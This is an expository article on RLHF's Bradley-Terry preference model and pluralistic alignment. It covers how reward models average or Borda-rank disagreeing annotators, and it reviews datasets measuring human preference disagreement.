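# Pluralistic alignment and the limits of the Bradley-Terry preference model in RLHF

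## What does RLHF assume about the people whose preferences it learns?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. These people, called annotators, compare two outputs and say which is better. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Developers of chat assistants rely on RLHF because most people can pick the better of two answers, though hardly anyone can write down a formula for a good one.

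Annotators do not all want the same thing. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to train or design models that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference. Much of this work starts from a criticism of the Bradley-Terry model, the component of RLHF that turns comparisons into scores.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the modern form of RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip they preferred in each pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The InstructGPT pipeline is a useful example because later papers tend to treat it as the standard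 case.

To train InstructGPT, about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 was trained on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model then generated several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them, four to nine at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons were used to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses to another 31,000 prompts scored higher. No human looked at those responses during training, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' rankings. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times bigger.

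Everything the last step knows about people comes through the reward model, so it matters how comparisons become numbers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If one response scores 3 and the other 2, the gap is 1 and the first should win 73% of the time; scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives over 99%.

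Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. It looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. With a gap of 1, a choice of the higher-scored response costs 0.31 and a choice of the lower-scored one costs 1.31. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose the first response. Taking that pair alone, the cheapest gap is the one at which the predicted probability equals the observed share: $\log(73/27)$, or very nearly 1. If 50 choose each, the cheapest gap is $\log 1 = 0$.

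The last step needs some restraint, because the reward model is only accurate on responses like those it trained on. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the supervised model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution lies from the second and is zero when they coincide. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

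$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with a score gap of 1. At $\beta=1$ the trained policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ by about 22,000 to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so in practice developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning.

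Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solves this equation for the reward, which becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, so the comparisons can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it adds no new assumptions about people. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as equivalent to fitting a reparametrised Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that DPO inherits the problem of pooling many evaluators into one score, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

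### Where the formula comes from

The model's treatment of disagreement has its origins in psychology, long before machine learning. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called a discriminal process, and that these reactions lie along a single "psychological continuum". The reaction can vary between occasions, so the same observer may reverse a close judgment.

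In the modern notation of Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), item $i$ has a true strength $\lambda_i$, the observer perceives $\lambda_i+\varepsilon_i$ with an independent error $\varepsilon_i$, and the item with the higher perceived strength wins. Gaussian errors give Thurstone's model, and errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, give the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The two models usually fit data about equally well.

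Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it to rate chess players in the late 1920s. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. Many RLHF papers therefore call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

The terms "true strength" and "error" suit judgments about which of two weights is heavier better than they suit opinions. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), Thurstone wrote that judgments of opinion have no objective criterion of correctness, and that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments". On that reading, a 73% share records how many judgments were alike and does not imply that the other 27% were mistakes.

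The 2017 work on Atari and robots by Christiano and colleagues tends to describe disagreement as error. It treats the reward as a latent factor behind "the human's judgments", in the singular, and assumes a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. The contractors were comparing short clips against a task description of a sentence or two, so most disagreement plausibly was error. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the 10% allowance but kept the formula, which describes a single judge, even though they had a team of 40 people judging open-ended text that occasionally touched on controversial subjects.

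### Three assumptions in one equation

The "Bradley-Terry assumption" is at least three assumptions, though people often speak of it as one. Each can fail while the other two hold.

One assumption is that every response has a single score, and that these scores determine the probability of every pairwise preference. This is a strong restriction even on one person's preferences. If she prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model adds the two score gaps and requires that she prefer A to C 88% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with only $n-1$ free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities from nine parameters. No set of scores can represent cyclic preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

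Another assumption is that the scores are the same for everybody. The reward function $r(x,y)$ takes a prompt and a response, but has no argument for the person judging. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "unimodal" assumption, meaning that all human preferences derive from a single utility function. The term comes from statistics, where a unimodal distribution has one peak. If each annotator is a point in a space of possible reward functions, a unimodal population forms one cluster, while a multimodal population forms several, such as one of people who like detailed answers and another of people who like brief ones. Taken literally, the equation puts everybody at the same point, which is stricter than requiring a single cluster, but the scatter within a tight cluster does little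 harm.

Finally, the model assumes that when an annotator picks the lower-scored response, the choice is an independent random draw, unrelated to her other answers or to anyone else's. This can fail even among people who want the same thing. If tired annotators all tend to mistake length for quality, their errors will favor longer responses and will not average out, however many comparisons a developer buys. Ouyang and colleagues encountered a milder failure of independence. One annotator's ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons that cannot contradict each other. When the team shuffled such comparisons into the dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons for a prompt together in one training example.

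Some papers treat these assumptions separately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists intransitive preferences and differences between annotators as separate violations with separate remedies. Poddar and colleagues stress that they are concerned with people who are each consistent but want different things, rather than with inconsistent people. The second and third assumptions are the easiest to confuse because, when the reward function doesn't take the person as an input, the model can only treat stable differences between people as noise.

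Disagreement between annotators repeats, but noise does not. An annotator who chose an answer by mistake will probably choose differently if she sees the comparison again, and the mistake doesn't help predict her next answer. An annotator who chose the brief answer because she likes brief answers will choose it again tomorrow, and will probably choose the brief answer to the next prompt too. Preferences that differ between people in this stable way are called heterogeneous preferences.

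### Indifference and conflict get the same score

Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses to one prompt, one detailed and one concise. Suppose annotators split evenly between them. The table shows three populations that would produce this split, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each person's gap is their score for the detailed response minus their score for the concise one.

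| Population | Each person's own gap | Share choosing the detailed response | Gap the reward model learns | Chance that one person answers the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Two equal camps, mildly opposed | +1 or −1 | 50% | 0 | 61% |
| Two equal camps, firmly opposed | +5 or −5 | 50% | 0 | 99% |

In the first population, nobody minds which response the model gives. In the last, either response disappoints half the users, but a model that chose its response according to each user's group could satisfy nearly all of them. The reward model learns a gap of 0 in every case. The populations differ only in the last column, and filling it in requires asking the same identified person repeated questions. The standard loss does not use that information.

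Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as equally good, and their loss counted such a comparison as half a vote for each clip. Two annotators who both declare a tie therefore have exactly the same effect on the loss as two who make opposite choices, so the loss cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. The same ambiguity arises when preferences are uneven. A learned reward gap of 1 could mean that everybody mildly prefers the first response, or that 73% of people always prefer it and 27% never do.

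Agreement rates do not help much either. In all three rows of the table, two annotators drawn at random agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, contractors would agree about that often whether they all shared one view of the better response and picked it 84% of the time, or a fixed 84% of them always preferred one response and the remaining 16% always preferred the other.

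Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their contractors shared a scale. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, against 72.4% on contractors whose choices had been in the training data. Most of what the reward model learned therefore carried over to new people, which is evidence that preferences in this pool had a shared component. It is weaker evidence that they had no other component, because the contractors were hired partly for agreeing with the researchers, and a reward model that always sided with a stable majority would pass the same test. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, and that where contractors disagree a single model is unlikely to suit all of them. They could not identify those disagreements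 because, to save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor.

The Bradley-Terry model is still a reasonable choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model and a useful approximation that often works well, and InstructGPT is an example of its success. But the model is a hypothesis about annotators, and *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin et al., 2023) treats the process that generates people's choices as essentially an empirical question. Answering it requires data in which several people judge the same pair and each judgment is linked to the person who made it.

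## How much do people disagree about which response is better?

Few datasets contain several judgments of the same pair, because each extra judgment costs about as much as a new comparison. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four people from a pool of 189 online workers compared each pair. They picked a response or called it a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 American crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* counts a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

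"Diverging Preferences" (Zhang et al., 2024) calls a pair of responses "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement as a data-cleaning step.

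The 39% may overstate differences in taste, because larger panels are more likely to split. If each annotator had an independent 15% chance of picking the less popular response, a panel of four would split on 48% of pairs even if they all had the same taste. Random error is less likely to explain the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

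People seem to disagree less when questions have right answers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of trained experts and outside annotators on 209 pairs that included mathematics, logic and tables. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the rest, one group saw a tie. The 4.5% is not directly comparable with the 39%, because two verdicts have fewer chances to conflict than four.

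### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and identified ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause, with moderate agreement (kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
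|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth and assumed expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
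| Refusal | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Ambiguous prompts also cause disagreement. When a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, it introduced itself as a server in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. Two annotators with identical tastes could easily disagree about which the user wanted. Disagreements over refusals come closer to a conflict of values, and they are much more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to elicit harmful answers.

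Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error, but their labels support a weaker claim. Two people can reasonably disagree when responses differ greatly in length, but that difference doesn't show that the person who chose the short response would choose it again, or would choose short responses elsewhere. The errors category is also mixed, since an annotator may have missed a factual mistake or noticed it and thought it minor.

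Annotators can also disagree because they understand the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could answer consistently, so asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal that they interpret the word differently. A developer might want the model to adapt to differences in taste or values, but should rewrite a question that annotators interpret differently. If the user's prompt was ambiguous, the model could ask what the user wants.

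### Reward models do not notice the split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained one version on the majority verdict for each pair, a common way to clean up multiple labels, and another on every individual judgment. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-trained model gave the higher-scoring response an average 79% chance of winning, and its predictions for contested pairs were about as decisive. Training on every judgment made predictions less decisive overall, averaging 67% on agreed pairs, but the model still did not separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

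A second test measured more directly whether reward models give contested pairs smaller score gaps than agreed pairs. It used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), scored 0.49 and 0.40.

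The Bradley-Terry loss gives a training pair a gap of 0 when its annotators split evenly, but in these results the model has to predict from the text of a new pair that people will split. This is probably difficult because contested responses often differ a great deal, for instance in length. A model that has learned to reward length on average will put a large gap between a long response and a short one, whether or not people are divided over them.

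Language models acting as judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. With the judging prompt that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, they picked one in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed (73.1%). They picked a winner in 42.6% of pairs that most annotators called a tie.

Later studies found similar problems using different tests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 judgments of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less closely on responses of comparable quality that divided the annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models on people's choices between two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on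 stored personal information. Even with access to that information, the models predicted users' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average. This study tested how well models predict individual preferences, not how well they detect disagreement, but it gives no sign that the problem has disappeared in newer reward models.

### Wider populations and narrow choices

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 cover everyday requests and English-speaking crowdworkers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreement where they most expected it. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses, and asked them to talk to language models about anything they liked, their values, and something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and participants rated each reply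 on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile of the participant.

Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them in an AI model. Most people valued factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Participants also disagreed when rating actual responses. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts from different people, such as a question about whether God exists, asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants. They report that people's preferences still differed when the topic was fixed.

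Even the most popular model among American participants was rated highest only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues infer that we shouldn't expect any single model to satisfy everyone. That may well be true, but the 45% is weak evidence for it. Random choice among four models would give each 25%, and even if everyone had the same tastes, no model could be sure of a majority if several seemed about equally good.

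In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta tried to measure differences in values more directly. They commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each one, chose among four responses in a local language. One response was a Llama model's default reply. The researchers wrote or selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts secular-rational values with traditional ones, and the second contrasts self-expression (individual autonomy) with survival (economic and physical security). In the researchers' example of the first dimension, a user writes about struggling with a loss, and some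 people would want a reply that affirms their faith while others would want a secular one.

Each person's score on a dimension was the average of about seven choices. In every country the scores formed a single hump centred near "balanced", so these populations do not divide into separate groups, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of the spread must be due to chance, because each score rests on so few choices. If people picked at random among the three written responses, their scores would also centre on "balanced", with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

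The models varied much less than the people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. Nearly all the English answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because people chose from responses designed to span the values while the models wrote freely. But developers usually produce the candidates for preference data by having models write freely. When a model generated four responses to a prompt in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

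Jiang and colleagues found that models also give similar answers to creative requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

This limits what preference data can reveal, since people can choose only from the responses they are shown. In one experiment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept the PRISM prompts and responses but replaced the participants' choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value. Models fine-tuned on these choices barely shifted towards that value, because the candidate responses were too alike. PRISM therefore probably understates how far its participants disagree about values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the coverage of traditional responses from 15% to 60%, and of survival responses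 from 30% to 53%.

The Meta team used this technique to build Community Alignment. The dataset's February 2026 version has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, while PRISM has 27,172 sets of rated responses. Two-thirds of the Community Alignment comparisons are in languages other than English. Researchers can study one person's choices across many prompts, because the median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. They can also study disagreement over a single prompt, because at least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts.

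### Differences between groups and within them

Demographic groups do differ in which models they prefer. In PRISM, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, while a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these differences are probably sampling noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 random participants were already unstable. A change in rank also doesn't measure how much of the variation between individuals a person's region explains.

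Identity had a detectable but limited influence on what participants talked about. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of each identity category on each topic and found that 11% of these effects were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

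Community Alignment's survey similarly found people with all four combinations of values in each of the five countries, so knowing someone's country leaves much uncertainty about which response they will choose. Social surveys give a rough idea of how much of the variation group membership might explain, though they measure attitudes rather than preferences between responses. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. The rest is variation among people with the same political views, or measurement error. When language models were asked to imitate survey respondents, political views explained 60–69% of the variation in their answers about gender roles. A developer who replaced human annotators with simulated ones could therefore greatly overestimate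 how much groups differ.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, recommends using demographic labels to define and audit a population, but not to assume that everyone in a group shares one viewpoint. The evidence fits this advice. Labels can show whether a model serves one group worse than another, but they are a poor substitute for asking individuals what they prefer.

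### Asking the same person twice

Researchers need to ask people the same question more than once to tell stable differences from error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for choices they had originally marked "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. If people were equally likely to slip on every pair, a rate of 68% would correspond to choosing their usual favourite 80% of the time. The sample is small, and sampling error alone could put the 68% figure anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

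That 68% is lower than the 72.6% at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. This does not mean that people agree with strangers more than with themselves, because the tasks were different. The two rates are informative only when they come from the same pairs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ picks the first response in a pair, $A_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one person gives the same answer twice, and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the chance that two different people give the same answer. If every answer is an independent draw from the person's own $p_i$, then

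$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(A_{\text{same}}-A_{\text{diff}}\big).$$

If people agree with themselves no more often than they agree with each other, everybody has the same $p_i$ and all the disagreement is noise. If people repeated their own choices 80% of the time and matched a stranger's 65% of the time, the variance of $p_i$ would be 0.075, which puts a typical person about 27 percentage points from the average. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 measure how often people agree with each other but not how often they repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures repeats, but each participant judged responses to her own queries, so it can't measure agreement between people. The evidence that people disagree is much stronger than any estimate of how much of that disagreement is stable.

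Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 accidental repeats in PRISM, where one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. They judged that in 25 of these the participant had no real opinion to report. One person greeted a model with "Hello" three times, received the same polite reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases involved content that a reasonable person could see in more than one way, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one participant rated 87 and later 54. The researchers chose all 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the counts describe kinds of instability, not how common it is.

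The wording of a prompt also affects how people rate it. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of pairs of prompts that meant the same thing. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in who was inconsistent, so a developer could not use them to screen out unreliable annotators.

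The errors also did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. But people who scatter their ratings across the scale may simply end up with averages near the middle, which looks permissive if most prompts are harmful. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could also remove people who really are more permissive, along with those who are not paying attention.

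## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn when people disagree?

Nobody has measured well how much of the disagreement between annotators is stable, but we can still work out what a Bradley-Terry reward model does with the stable part. Much of the answer comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the reward model as input. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, but the instructions she was following and lapses of attention also count.

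### The fit averages choices, not utilities

Take two responses to one prompt. Let $\Delta_i$ be person $i$'s own score for the first response minus their score for the second, and suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own gap. If the developer picks annotators at random and does not record who they are, the share of choices that go to the first response is

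$$\bar p=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big].$$

The reward model learns the gap that reproduces this share:

$$\hat\Delta=\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

If everybody has the same reward gap, the learned gap equals the average gap, $\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i]$, which a developer might have wanted. Otherwise the two usually differ, because the logistic function turns each person's gap into a probability before averaging. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a huge gap affects the average hardly more than a large one.

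Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. This helps most users slightly but seriously hurts the students who need the grant.

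The example has no numbers, so suppose that 80% of users prefer the response without grant information by a gap of 1, and 20% prefer the response with it by a gap of 10. The share of choices that go against the information is

$$\bar p = 0.8\,\sigma(1)+0.2\,\sigma(-10)\approx 0.8\times 0.731+0.2\times 0.00005\approx 0.585,$$

and the reward model learns a gap of $\log(0.585/0.415)\approx 0.34$ in favor of leaving it out. Average utility points the other way. The gaps average $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 10=-1.2$, which favors including the information by 1.2.

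Raising the low-income students' gap from 10 to 1,000 would leave the learned gap at 0.34, while lowering it to 1 would raise the learned gap to 0.57. The strength of their preference matters only because it makes their choices more consistent, and at a gap of 5 their choices are already more than 99% consistent. The majority's near-indifference also reduces its influence, since people with a gap of 1 choose against their own preference 27% of the time. With these gaps, the learned reward would favor the low-income students' preferred response if they made up more than about 32% of users. Under average utility, they would need to make up only about 9%. Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly use a simpler model in which people always choose the response they prefer. In that model, intensity makes no difference, and the students would need a majority.

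Average utility is not obviously the right standard either. It treats one person's gap of 10 as worth ten times another person's gap of 1, and choices provide little evidence for such a ratio. Someone with a gap of 10 would pick their less preferred response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and someone with a gap of 5 about once in 150, so telling them apart would take many comparisons from each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Still, the example shows that the learned reward can't be read as a measure of average benefit, because here even its sign is wrong.

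### With several responses, the fit ranks by Borda count

With a single pair of responses, the reward model can match the observed share exactly. With three or more responses, it usually can't match every pair's share. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned scores rank responses by Borda count if the data are unlimited, every pair comes up equally often, and the reward function can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. In an election with full rankings, this amounts to each voter giving a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate.

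The proof is short. Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $c$, and add a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$ to the loss, which stops the scores from running off to infinity. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero:

$$\lambda r(a)+\sum_{c\neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c))-p(a,c)\big]=0.$$

Now move the observed shares to the left and add $\tfrac12$ to both sides, as though each response also played a drawn match against itself:

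$$\tfrac12+\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)=h(r(a)),\qquad h(t)=\lambda t+\sum_{c}\sigma(t-r(c)).$$

The left side is the Borda count, apart from a constant and a change of scale. On the right, $h$ is the same increasing function of $t$ for every response, so one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive essentially this equation and point out that it determines the scores themselves as well as their order. The fitted model reproduces each response's total share of wins (exactly in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero), but it need not reproduce the result of any particular pair.

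For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses accordingly. With a negligible penalty, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first response | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
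| B against C | 100% | 82% |

In both columns, the shares for A add up to 1.2 and those for B add up to 1.4. B gets the highest score even though 60% of annotators like A best. This is because B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time.

One could defend this result because nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last, and a company might well prefer a response that everybody finds acceptable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which three people out of five rank the colors blue, red, green and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 points to blue's 6, which the paper calls counterintuitive, although red is also nobody's last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that favoring compromise in this way may be one reason why models can feel like "the safe average" even apart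 from safety training. That is plausible, but blandness could have other causes, such as the narrow range of responses that models write in the first place.

The theorem assumes that every response can have its own score, but a real reward model is a neural network that has to generalize. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a small simulation to check whether a learned utility function still follows the Borda count. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth $a$ to everybody, and options from 0.8 up are worth $2a$ to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average utility is always $a$, so option 0.9 is better on average than option 0.7. But the Borda count is 0.8 for option 0.7 and only 0.5 for option 0.9, because half the population prefers nearly any other option to 0.9. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count rather than the average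 utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on language data with a known conflict. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some comparisons record which response is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not indicate which criterion applied. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. Training on both gave 25.1%, not far from halfway between the two. One would expect this result if the fit averages over conflicting judgments, though it doesn't test the Borda count specifically.

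### The comparison set can change the winner

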